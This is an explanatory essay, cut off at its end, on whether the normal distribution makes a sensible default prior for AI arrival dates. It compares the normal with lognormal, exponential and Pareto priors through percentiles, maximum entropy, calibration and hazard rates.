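# The normal distribution as a default prior for AI timelines and scenarios

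## What it means to put a bell curve on the future of AI

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches some stated level. Because nobody knows the date, the spread of the distribution matters at least as much as its middle, and anyone who writes down a timeline has to choose a shape for it. The familiar first choice is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve.

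Suppose a forecaster's middle guess for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that causes civilisation-scale change, is 2034, and she is 80% sure that the date falls between 2028 and 2040. Those three numbers don't determine how much likelier 2034 is than 2030, or whether the 10% left over on the late side sits mostly in the early 2040s or stretches to the end of the century. Choosing a distribution determines all of this, including parts she may never have thought about.

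### The vocabulary

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. It can already reflect earlier evidence. In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson starts from a guess at how easy artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) would be to develop, then updates it on the fact that nobody had developed AGI by 2020. He still calls the result a prior, since more evidence can follow. A *default prior* is the distribution a person uses when they have no specific reason to choose another shape.

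The *density* of a distribution over dates is the probability per year near a given date. A density of 0.08 at 2034 means roughly an 8% chance that the event falls in a one-year window around then. Summing the density up to a given date gives the *cumulative probability*, the chance that the event has happened by then. The 10th *percentile* is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, and the *median* is the 50th percentile. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, with 10% of the probability on either side.

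The *mode* is the date where the density peaks. The *mean* is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. The *standard deviation* measures how spread out the dates are around the mean (formally, it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean).

The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability density peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some date after 2050. Ord objects that almost everyone would hear a single-year summary such as "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", which is nothing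 like what Kokotajlo believes.

The mean can be even further off. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040, the mean was 2081, and the standard deviation was 153 years. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so outliers could only raise the mean. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about a third of the answers before 2012, which the form did not allow.

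There is a further problem with means, which is that AGI may never arrive. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, points out that any probability at all on "never" makes the expected arrival date infinite or undefined. The post's guess is that people who say they have a two-year timeline usually mean the median. Medians survive some probability on "never", as long as it stays below half. (Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. About one respondent in six had ticked that box when asked for the year of 90% probability.)

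### From an interval to a normal

Two numbers fix a normal distribution, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, and the usual shorthand is N(mean, standard deviation). NIST's *Normal Distribution*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the density as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The exponent depends on the squared distance from the mean, μ, so the density is symmetric around μ and falls with distance, slowly at first and then very fast. The mean, median and mode all equal μ. The total probability from minus infinity to plus infinity is 1, so the distribution gives no probability to AI never arriving.

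In a normal distribution, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, about 95% within two and about 99.7% within three. Forecasters can work backwards from this 68-95-99.7 rule to choose a standard deviation that matches their confidence. The forum post *Use Normal Predictions* demonstrates this with a forecast of Joe Biden's share of the vote in the 2020 US election. Polls suggested a mean of 54%. A standard deviation of two points would have implied a 97.5% chance that Biden would win more than half the vote, which the forecaster thought was too high. Four points would have implied 84%, which the forecaster thought was too low. The forecaster settled on three points, and Biden got 52%.

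An 80% interval is enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior. The 10th and 90th percentiles of any normal lie 1.28 standard deviations from its mean, so the mean is the midpoint of the interval and the standard deviation is half its width divided by 1.28. (For a 90% interval, the divisor is 1.645.) The interval from 2028 to 2040 has its midpoint at 2034 and a half-width of 6 years, and dividing 6 by 1.28 gives a standard deviation of about 4.7 years. The forecaster's prior, read as a normal, is N(2034, 4.7).

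To get the probability of arrival by a given date, we count how many standard deviations the date lies from 2034 and look up the cumulative probability. The table does this for the start of three different years. Its last column shows the results when the same interval is fitted with a *logistic* distribution, another symmetric bell-shaped curve. A commenter on *Use Normal Predictions* noted that the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logistic by default because its tails are slightly heavier.

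| Date | Standard deviations from 2034 | Normal: arrival by then | Normal: arrival later | Logistic: arrival later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −0.85 | 20% | 80% | 81% |
| 2045 | +2.35 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 2060 | +5.55 | all but certain | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 14,000 |

The two curves share a median and an 80% interval, and most people would struggle to tell them apart on a plot. Their probabilities for 2030 agree to within about a percentage point, but their probabilities of no transformative AI by 2060 differ by a factor of about 5,000. The forecaster supplied no information about 2060 beyond the 10% she gave to everything after 2040. The normal puts nine tenths of that 10% in the five years before 2045 and leaves a 1 in 70 million chance of no transformative AI by 2060. She would very likely reject that number if asked about it directly, and she would be right to. Her interval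 was a fine statement of what she believed, and the absurd number came from fitting a normal to it.

A normal distribution can fit a forecast only if the median is halfway between the two ends of the interval. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The midpoint of that interval falls in the 2070s, so no normal distribution can match all three numbers.

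### Lognormals, heavy tails and deep uncertainty

A *lognormal* distribution describes a positive quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. It is skewed to the right and suits guesses of the form "within a factor of two either way". Unlike a normal distribution, it cannot go below zero. *Use Normal Predictions* gives the example of a N(3000, 1500) forecast for the dollar price of Bitcoin, which implies a 2.5% chance of a negative price.

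A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but the normal and logistic are not, so the gap in the table is a mild example of the effect of changing the tail.

*Deep uncertainty* means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also applies the term to cases where people cannot agree how to value the possible outcomes.

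### Date, input and outcome

"A normal prior on the future of AI" could mean a normal distribution over the arrival date, over some quantity that a model converts into a date, or over how well things go. People switch between these meanings, but a good reason for using a normal distribution for one of them often doesn't support using it for another.

A bell curve over AI dates needs a defined event, and the choice of event can move the answer by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from the onset of measurable effects on society. With electricity, productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. A computer scientist who predicts AGI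 by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be correct. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging those dates, or drawing one bell curve wide enough to cover both, would not give a forecast for any particular event.

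Forecasters can put a distribution on an input, such as a growth rate, an amount of computing power or a doubling time, and use a model to calculate the date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, contains a model simple enough to work through by hand. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

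In this simple model, a bell curve on the growth rate produces a lopsided distribution over dates, with the longer tail on the late side, because the model divides by the rate. A doubling time of 5 months is 2.4 doublings a year and gives a wait of 21 months. Raising the rate to 3.6 shortens the wait to 14 months, while lowering it by the same amount, to 1.2, lengthens the wait to 42. A bell curve on the doubling time would produce a symmetric distribution, because the model multiplies by the doubling time, so the forecaster has to know which of the two quantities her bell curve describes.

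Dividing by an uncertain quantity can make the expected wait infinite, even when the logarithm of that quantity follows an ordinary bell curve. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion, in which AI research feeds on its own results and growth runs away if a "returns" parameter exceeds a critical value of 1. As an illustration, the paper puts a lognormal prior on that parameter, with 90% of the probability between 0.727 and 2.094, and finds a 74% chance that it exceeds 1. If it does, growth is certain to run away, but the waiting time varies as one over the parameter's margin above 1. Because the prior gives some probability to values just above 1, where the wait is enormous, the expected wait is infinite. In the far tail, doubling the length of the wait only halves the chance of exceeding it. The paper notes that checking this calculation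 does not validate the prior.

Unlike either of these quantities, the value of the outcome has no natural unit, so a normal distribution over it depends on a scale somebody has to invent. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem by offering five categories for the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. On average, their respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", which the survey described as existential catastrophe. A bell curve centred near neutral would make neutral outcomes the most likely, but these respondents gave them less probability than either extreme.

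### What forecasters do with the date

Forecasters rarely use a plain normal distribution for the arrival date of AGI. Their published forecasts mostly have an early peak and a long late tail. An answer in a LessWrong thread, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. log-normal)*, complains that people typically assume a normal distribution around 2040, give or take ten years, which may be true in casual conversation. Another answer in the thread calls the lognormal a good first guess for AGI timelines but says its tails are too small at both ends.

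People who derive a distribution from a theory of how AI gets built also tend not to arrive at a normal one. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economics paper, treats transformative AI as the result of a number of technical breakthroughs, with one chance at a breakthrough each month and an uncertain probability of success. The waiting time then follows a negative beta binomial distribution, which the paper cuts off at 60 years to keep the computation manageable. In a working paper described in *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen argue for a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed and declines from a peak at its start. They apply it to a slightly different event, when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI. They conclude that a Pareto distribution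 calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median.

Serious AI timeline models that use normal distributions mostly apply them to the logarithm of an input. The distribution over dates is then calculated from the inputs and need not be normal.

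## Why the normal is a default, and when the reasons hold

People defend the normal as a default on three main grounds. The first is the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small effects are close to normal. The second is maximum entropy, a rule that picks out the normal as the distribution with the fewest assumptions beyond a mean and a standard deviation. The third is that a normal is easy to write down and check. Each defence works for some quantities, but all three are weak for the date on which AI reaches some level.

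### Adding up many small effects

The simplest version of the central limit theorem starts with n random quantities that are independent of one another and share a single distribution, with mean 0 and a finite standard deviation σ. Add them and divide by the square root of n:

$$S_n = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

As n grows, the distribution of this sum approaches N(0, σ), almost regardless of how the individual terms are distributed. In *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?* (2014), the philosopher Aidan Lyon shows that the sum of just four terms with flat distributions already has a distribution very much like a bell curve.

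The Lindeberg–Feller version of the theorem lets the terms have different distributions, provided they are independent and meet a condition which guarantees that each term's variance is small next to the total. Other versions tolerate some dependence. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives the general requirement in the notebook page *Central Limit Theorem(s)* (2024): the number of effectively independent contributions has to keep growing, no single term can dominate, and correlations can't be so strong that a fluctuation in one term permanently shifts everything else.

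Lyon complains that scientists cite the central limit theorem much more often than they check its conditions. One of his examples is a baker who weighs every ingredient precisely except the flour, which he judges by eye. The loaf's weight is a sum, but most of its variation comes from the flour, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a bell curve.

Arrival dates have the same problem as the loaf, and others too. A date can be a sum if the remaining stages of development have to follow one another. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated the arrival of a superhuman coder partly by adding up the time needed to cross seven gaps in ability. Seven is not many, and the gaps are very unequal. Lifland's 80% interval is 2 to 144 months for the largest gap and half a month to 4 months for the smallest. If we treat all seven as independent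 lognormals, which is only roughly right for the largest, the largest gap accounts for close to 90% of the variance of the total.

The gaps aren't independent either. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled them with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one ability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. Suppose a technology needs ten more stages, and the forecaster's standard deviation for each is one year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √10, or about 3.2 years. If every pair of stages has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 7.4 years. Splitting the work into more stages doesn't remove the effect of a common cause, such as a chip shortage or a fall in investment. If it delays every stage, the total delay grows in proportion to the number of stages, while the independent errors grow only with its square root. With enough stages, the distribution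 for the date takes the shape of the distribution for the common cause, which may not be normal.

One repair Lyon considers is to group factors that depend on each other and treat each group as a single term. But if factor 3 depends on both factor 1 and factor 2, all three must go in the same group, even if 1 and 2 are unrelated. In a densely connected system, most of the factors end up grouped together, and one term dominates the sum again. Computing power, money and skilled researchers affect nearly every stage of AI development, so it is hard to see how the groups could stay small.

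Often the date isn't a sum. In the dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes AGI as arriving when the available hardware, which rises over time, meets the hardware required, which falls as knowledge accumulates. If AGI instead needs several ingredients that people develop in parallel, it arrives when the last one is ready. The central limit theorem covers neither case. When factors multiply, the theorem applies to their logarithms, which leads to a lognormal. It also requires finite variance, so it doesn't apply to waits like the one in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, which has an infinite expected length.

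Many things influence the date of AGI, but that doesn't guarantee that some way of dividing them up satisfies the theorem. Lyon objects that an argument from the number of influences would also apply to quantities that aren't normal. Suppose the heights of the men at a university are normal around 175 cm, and define a new quantity by adding 40 cm to every height below 175 and subtracting 40 cm from all the others. Just as many factors determine the new quantity, yet its distribution has two separate humps. An example from AI is the doubling time of coding uplift and its growth rate in doublings per year. The same influences determine both, but they can't both be normal because one is the reciprocal of the other.

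Lyon thinks the central limit theorem probably explains why sample averages tend to be normal. Statisticians design samples so that the observations are as close as possible to independent and identically distributed. The sampling error of an opinion poll is a good candidate for a normal distribution, but a bias shared by all pollsters is not, because averaging more polls doesn't remove it.

### The least committal distribution

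The other theoretical defence doesn't need any story about how the quantity comes about. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wanted a rule under which two people with the same information would always assign the same prior. His proposal was to take all the distributions that agree with the information and choose the one with the greatest entropy, where the entropy of a density p is

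$$H(p) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, given a finite list of outcomes and no other information. Jaynes described the maximum-entropy choice as the one that "assumes the least" about the unknown quantity.

If the information consists of a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the quantity can take any value on the real line, the maximum-entropy distribution is the normal. Knill (2026), in lecture notes for a Harvard course, points to the Gibbs inequality as the way to show it. Let q be the normal with that mean and standard deviation, and p any other density with the same two numbers. The inequality gives

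$$-\int p\,\log p\;dx \;\le\; -\int p\,\log q\;dx$$

The logarithm of q is a constant minus (x − μ)²/2σ², so the right-hand side depends on p only through the average squared distance from μ. That average is σ² under both p and q. The right-hand side therefore equals the entropy of q, and the entropy of p cannot exceed it.

The proof is sound, but the maximum-entropy distribution depends on what is known. One reply in Linch's (2020) forum thread, *What are some low-information priors that you find practically useful*, notes that it is the exponential when a quantity can't be negative and only its mean is known. A wait for transformative AI can't be negative. If the mean wait is seven years from the start of 2027, the exponential gives a 0.9% chance of no transformative AI by 2060. The forecaster's N(2034, 4.7), which is the maximum-entropy distribution for a known mean and standard deviation,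 has the same mean date but gives a chance of 1 in 70 million.

Even with the same kind of information, the maximum-entropy distribution depends on the scale. Jaynes conceded in his abstract that the results for a continuous quantity change when it is described with a different parameter. Suppose a forecaster offers only an 80% interval for the wait, from 1 to 13 years. A normal fitted to the years has its median at 7 years, in 2034. A normal fitted to the logarithm of the years, which is a lognormal on the years, has its median at 3.6 years, in 2030, and gives a 1.3% chance of no arrival by 2060. Each curve is the least committal one for the mean and variance on its own scale, so maximum entropy doesn't determine which scale to use.

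The *principle of indifference*, the older rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another, has the same defect. A commenter in Linch's thread illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet. If we spread the probability evenly over side lengths, the chance that a cube has a side shorter than 1 foot is 1/2. Those same cubes have faces smaller than 1 square foot, out of a maximum of 4, so spreading the probability evenly over face areas gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

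This problem arises in work on AI timelines. Davidson's framework, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), counts each unit of some input to AI research, which could be calendar time, researcher-years or computing power, as a trial that might have produced AGI but so far hasn't. It starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which spreads probability evenly over the unknown chance that a trial succeeds. If sixty years of research have passed without AGI, Laplace's rule with one trial per year gives about a 25% chance of AGI in the next twenty years. If the field grows fast enough for those twenty years to contain as many researcher-years as the past sixty, counting researcher-years instead gives about 50%.

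Jaynes's own remedy was to find changes of description that leave the problem unchanged and require that they leave the prior unchanged too. This gives a uniform prior over a quantity when its zero point is arbitrary, and over its logarithm when its unit is arbitrary. An event in an AI timeline can be described by its calendar date, which has an arbitrary zero point, or by the waiting time until it happens, which has an arbitrary unit, so the remedy gives two different priors for the same event.

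The maximum-entropy argument also needs a source for the variance. In Jaynes's worked example, about the position of an impurity atom in a crystal, X-ray experiments had supplied an average over many previous instances. Nobody has a record of previous arrivals of transformative AI, so a forecaster has only a few percentiles. Jaynes discussed information of this type (his example was a probability of at least 90% that a quantity exceeds 10) and admitted it was less clear how it could lead to a unique prior. It doesn't lead to one for the forecaster with 10% of her probability after 2040, since she can always raise the entropy by spreading that 10% over a longer stretch of the future. We got a standard deviation from her interval by dividing its half-width by 1.28, which is only right if the distribution is normal, so maximum entropy can't justify the normal here without assuming it first.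 Uncertainty about the standard deviation would also fatten the tails, as in Student's t distribution.

Some people use maximum entropy more loosely, as an argument for humility, but a distribution can be very spread out over years and still imply very high confidence about the period people are asking about. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that anyone who might be wrong about a short timeline should shift towards a higher-entropy distribution, and therefore towards a later median. Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It has much higher entropy, but it implies something like 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits he would call this overconfident.

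Jaynes's rule causes a similar problem with correlations, because it treats them as absent when there is no information about them. Another commenter in Linch's thread imagines a bag of 100 balls, each red or blue, and gives every possible colouring the same probability. After 99 red draws, the chance that the last ball is red is still only 50%. Most people reject that answer because they assume some common process coloured the balls. The reply that seems right for AI is that we are rarely completely ignorant, and that we throw away much of what we know when we pretend to be. A forecaster who knows that her ten stages share causes, but leaves this out because she can't put a number on it, gets a standard deviation of 3.2 years instead of 7.4.

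Shalizi's notes list the maximum-entropy property among the arguments for expecting normal fluctuations, with the comment "So what?" Lyon similarly worries that a measure of somebody's information doesn't explain why real loaves or heights follow a particular curve. That objection has less force against a prior, which is supposed to describe somebody's information. If a person knows only a mean and a variance on an agreed scale, the normal is a good choice. For AI dates, people have neither the variance nor the agreed scale, and they usually know other things too.

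### Easy to state and easy to check

A practical reason to use the normal is that it helps forecasters learn from their mistakes, which is the main subject of Refsgaard's post *Use Normal Predictions*. Someone who gives Biden a 91% chance of winning the popular vote learns almost nothing when he wins. Predictions of N(50.67, 0.5), N(54, 3) and N(58, 6) for his percentage of the vote all imply that same 91% chance, but a result of 52% should lead each forecaster to a quite different conclusion.

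Refsgaard's method converts each forecast into a *z-score*, the number of predicted standard deviations between the outcome and the predicted mean:

$$z = \frac{\text{outcome} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For a well-calibrated forecaster, the squares of these scores should average about 1. Refsgaard had two forecasts to check. The one for Biden's share of the vote was two points too high, so z = −2/3 ≈ −0.67. The other, made early in the 2020 lockdown, was for COVID deaths in Denmark by January 2022. It was N(15,000, 5,000), and the outcome was 3,200:

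$$z = \frac{3{,}200 - 15{,}000}{5{,}000} = -2.36$$

The root mean square of the two scores is the calibration factor:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67^2 + 2.36^2}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.44 + 5.57}{2}} \approx 1.73$$

On this evidence, Refsgaard's future intervals should be 73% wider. Two forecasts are very little evidence, as Refsgaard acknowledges. If the errors are normal, a 90% confidence interval for the true widening factor runs from 1.0 to 7.7. Nearly all of the evidence for widening comes from the COVID miss. Still, a forecaster can act on this estimate after two forecasts, whereas checking whether 99% yes-or-no predictions are calibrated takes hundreds.

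The replies to the post were mostly friendly, but they raised real problems. One commenter pointed out that Biden could have died before the election, and put the chance of such an event at 1% to 5%, while the normal gives essentially no chance to a vote share near zero. Refsgaard answered by splitting the forecast into a 97% chance that Biden lives and a normal for his vote share if he does. This works, but the overall forecast is then no longer a normal. The same commenter noted that when something grows exponentially, a few days' difference in people's behaviour can change the number of deaths by a factor of two or more, so forecasters should work with logarithms. Logarithms alone wouldn't have fixed the Danish forecast, because with a median of 15,000 and a standard deviation of a factor of two, 3,200 is still 2.2 standard deviations below the median. Others objected to the thin tails,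 including the commenter who brought up Metaculus's logistic default. One reader warned that habitually assuming normals could make people systematically overconfident.

Refsgaard conceded nearly all of this, calling one set of criticisms "spot on", and described normal predictions as a "gate way drug" to better ones. Refsgaard wrote that ideally everybody would use mixtures of distributions with wider tails, or proper models. The post aimed to take people who only make yes-or-no predictions from knowing one distribution to knowing two.

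The normal seems fine as a first step for that audience. Refsgaard defends ignoring the tails on the grounds that few outcomes land there, so a beginner should get the middle of the distribution right first. That is reasonable for someone who makes twenty forecasts a year and can correct their intervals as results come in. But transformative AI will arrive at most once, and by the time anyone can calculate the outcome's z-score, the forecast will have no further use. A forecaster can practise on nearer-term AI questions, but one of the critics, who uses Metaculus's percentile method, doubted that errors on unrelated questions such as elections and epidemics come from a common process.

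### When a normal is reasonable

A normal is a sensible choice for a quantity when the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Is the quantity a sum or average of several contributions, without one term or one shared cause behind most of the spread?
- Is the nearest impossible value at least three or four standard deviations from the mean?
- Would a normal fitted to the logarithm give nearly the same numbers?
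- Does the forecaster accept the probabilities far out in the tails, or, failing that, does nothing she cares about depend on them?

The ceiling on RE-Bench scores in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast does well on this test. RE-Bench is a set of AI research and engineering tasks with open-ended scores, on which the median human scored 0.66 after eight hours of work. To extrapolate AI progress on five of the seven tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time. Such a curve needs a ceiling, and nobody knew the highest achievable score, so they gave the ceiling a distribution of N(2.0, 0.25).

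The ceiling is an average over five tasks, which gives some support for a normal, though five is a small number and an optimistic estimator could have pushed up all five at once. Zero is eight standard deviations away, so the normal puts almost no probability on negative values. Its 80% interval runs from 1.68 to 2.32, and a lognormal with the same median and a similar relative spread would run from 1.70 to 2.35. Within this range, moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the date at which AI saturates the benchmark by only about half a year, so a somewhat fatter tail would matter little.

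The mean deserves more scrutiny than the shape. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. The normal puts 2.3% of its probability on ceilings below 1.5, in which case the curve never reaches saturation. But RE-Bench had estimated ceilings for its tasks, and they averaged 1.67. Centring the same normal on 1.67 would raise the 2.3% to about 25%, a much larger increase than any reasonable change to the tail would produce.

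For the date of saturation itself, Lifland and Jurkovic both used lognormals. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

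## What a normal prior says about an arrival date

Each day that passes without the event rules out a little more of a forecaster's distribution over arrival dates. This causes two problems for a normal prior. Part of the bell curve lies in the past, where the event can no longer happen, and the rest implies that the longer the event fails to happen, the shorter the expected remaining wait becomes.

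Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives transformative AI a median arrival date of January 1, 2032 and a 90th percentile of January 1, 2040. If her forecast is treated as a normal distribution, its mean is January 1, 2032 and its standard deviation is about 6.2 years, because the eight years between the two dates equal 1.28 standard deviations.

### Probability in the past

December 2026 is about five years, or 0.8 standard deviations, before the mean, and 21% of the normal distribution lies before that date. The forecaster knows that transformative AI hasn't arrived, so she has given about a fifth of her probability to arrival dates she knows are wrong.

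The usual repair is *truncation*, which means cutting off the past and dividing what remains by its total (here 0.79) so that the probabilities sum to 1 again. This moves the median to the autumn of 2033 and the 90th percentile to late 2040, so the result no longer matches her forecast. A different normal, roughly N(2023.4, 9.1), would have the right percentiles after truncation, but it peaks in 2023 and the cut removes 65% of it. Only the right-hand slope of the bell remains, with 2027 as the most likely single year.

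Truncation is right for a forecaster who held the normal before the years being cut off. If she had written down N(2032, 6.2) in 2016, only 0.5% of its probability would have been in the past. Cutting off the next eleven years would then be conditioning on non-arrival, an ordinary application of Bayes's rule, and the later median would reflect what she had learned. Truncation is a problem when she states the normal today, because she has already taken those years into account. How much this matters depends on the width of the forecast. The N(2034, 4.7) fitted earlier to an interval from 2028 to 2040 has only 7% of its probability before 2027.

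### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. For a distribution with density f and cumulative probability F, it is the density divided by the remaining probability:

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

A normal's density falls after the mean, but its remaining probability falls faster, so the hazard rate keeps rising. Far above the mean, the hazard rate is close to (t − μ)/σ², which grows without limit. Truncation doesn't change the hazard rate, because it divides the density and the remaining probability by the same number.

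The table compares four priors with a median of 2032. The lognormal describes the wait from December 2026 and also matches the 90th percentile of 2040. The exponential and the Pareto can't match both numbers, and their 90th percentiles fall in 2043 and 2072, respectively. The Pareto here gives a probability of 5/(5 + t) that the arrival still hasn't happened after t more years, as if people had already been searching for five years.

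| Prior | Hazard per year, December 2026 | 2032 | 2040 | 2050 | Median remaining wait if nothing has happened by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 1.3 years |
| Exponential | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 5 years |
| Lognormal | 0% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 5.2 years |
| Pareto | 20% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 28 years |

The year 2050 is 2.88 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.2% of the normal distribution lies beyond it. Half of that 0.2% lies beyond 3.10 standard deviations, which corresponds to the spring of 2051 and gives the 1.3 years. A forecaster who had expected AI in 2032 and still had not seen it 18 years later would therefore give even odds that it would arrive within the next 1.3 years.

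The difference appears well before 2050. If nothing has happened by 2032, the median remaining wait is 4.2 years under the normal and 3.3 under the lognormal. If nothing has still happened by 2040, which the forecaster gives a 10% chance, the median wait has fallen to 2.3 years under the normal but risen to 4.0 under the lognormal.

A prior should include any doubt its holder already has about her picture of AI development. If she can foresee that eight years of disappointment would lead her to decide the picture was wrong and start again, she already has some doubt about it. The normal therefore can't be defended on the grounds that a sensible person would abandon it by then. Giving some probability to slower pictures of AI development would fatten the late tail and slow the rise of the hazard rate, or reverse it.

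### What each shape assumes about research

A rising hazard suits a job whose size is roughly known. If a builder thinks a house will take about a year, and work has gone on for thirteen months, the house is probably nearly finished. Reliability engineers use rising hazards for parts that wear out, and *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) describes this as an ageing effect.

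AI research could have this structure too. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving considers a model in which the computing power needed for AGI is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between two bounds. The upper bound comes from an estimate of the computation that evolution needed to produce human intelligence. Each order of magnitude that developers pass without success leaves fewer to try, so the next one is more likely to be enough. The argument relies on the upper bound, so a forecaster who isn't confident that AGI will arrive before developers reach that bound has much less reason to expect a rising hazard. A normal distribution over the date implies this confidence even if the forecaster doesn't have it.

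The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so it is memoryless. It fits a breakthrough that could come at any time and is no more or less likely to come next year after fifty years of failure. A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* compares it to an attack that could come at any moment. A constant hazard is hard to believe for AI research, since the inputs have grown enormously and failures teach researchers something about the difficulty of the problem.

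Under a lognormal, the hazard starts at zero, climbs to a peak and then declines slowly. This fits a period of fast progress that either leads to AGI or slows down. In a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal" for this reason. The computing power used to train the leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argued that this could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and money. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the yearly probability of AGI would drop sharply. The yearly probability also falls under a normal after its peak, but Patel's reason for the fall would lower the hazard too, because developers who have stopped scaling up try fewer new things each year.

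*Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution* concludes from the declining hazard that a lognormal is unsuitable for survival or failure times, which seems too strong as a general rule. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) studied how long facts in databases last before newer ones replace them, and found that lognormals fitted the lifetimes better than the Weibull distribution, a standard choice for failure times. The hazard fell over most of the observed range, so older facts were less likely to be replaced.

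The lognormal's low probability just after its starting date is harder to defend for AI. Measured from December 2026, the lognormal in the table gives a 1.5% chance of arrival during 2027, whereas the truncated normal gives 6%. The lognormal's figure is low because of the choice of starting date, but AI research did not start over in December 2026. Counting from an earlier year would raise the near-term hazard, but the forecaster would again have to truncate the distribution to exclude dates that have already passed.

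The Pareto's hazard falls roughly as one over the elapsed time. One way to arrive at it is to assume that the true hazard is constant but unknown. Let the unknown rate be λ, and give it an exponential prior with density c·e^(−cλ). For any particular λ, the chance of no arrival in t years is e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible rates gives

$$\int_0^\infty c\,e^{-c\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{c}{c+t}$$

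and the corresponding hazard is 1/(c + t). No single rate has changed. The forecaster's estimate falls because a long wait is much less surprising if λ is low, so each year of failure shifts probability towards the low rates. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, use an argument of this kind as one of their justifications for a Pareto.

The Pareto distribution is also the mathematical form of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will continue to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if expected remaining lifetime is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law. By the same reasoning, if people have failed to build AGI for seventy years, we should expect them to go on failing for a time of the same order. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows how long people have been trying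 but nothing about their progress.

### A share for "never"

All four priors in the table assume that transformative AI arrives eventually. If a forecaster gives a probability q to its ever arriving, and S(t) is the chance that it would come later than t if it came at all, then her belief after an uneventful wait is

$$P(\text{ever} \mid \text{not by } t) = \frac{q\,S(t)}{q\,S(t) + (1-q)}$$

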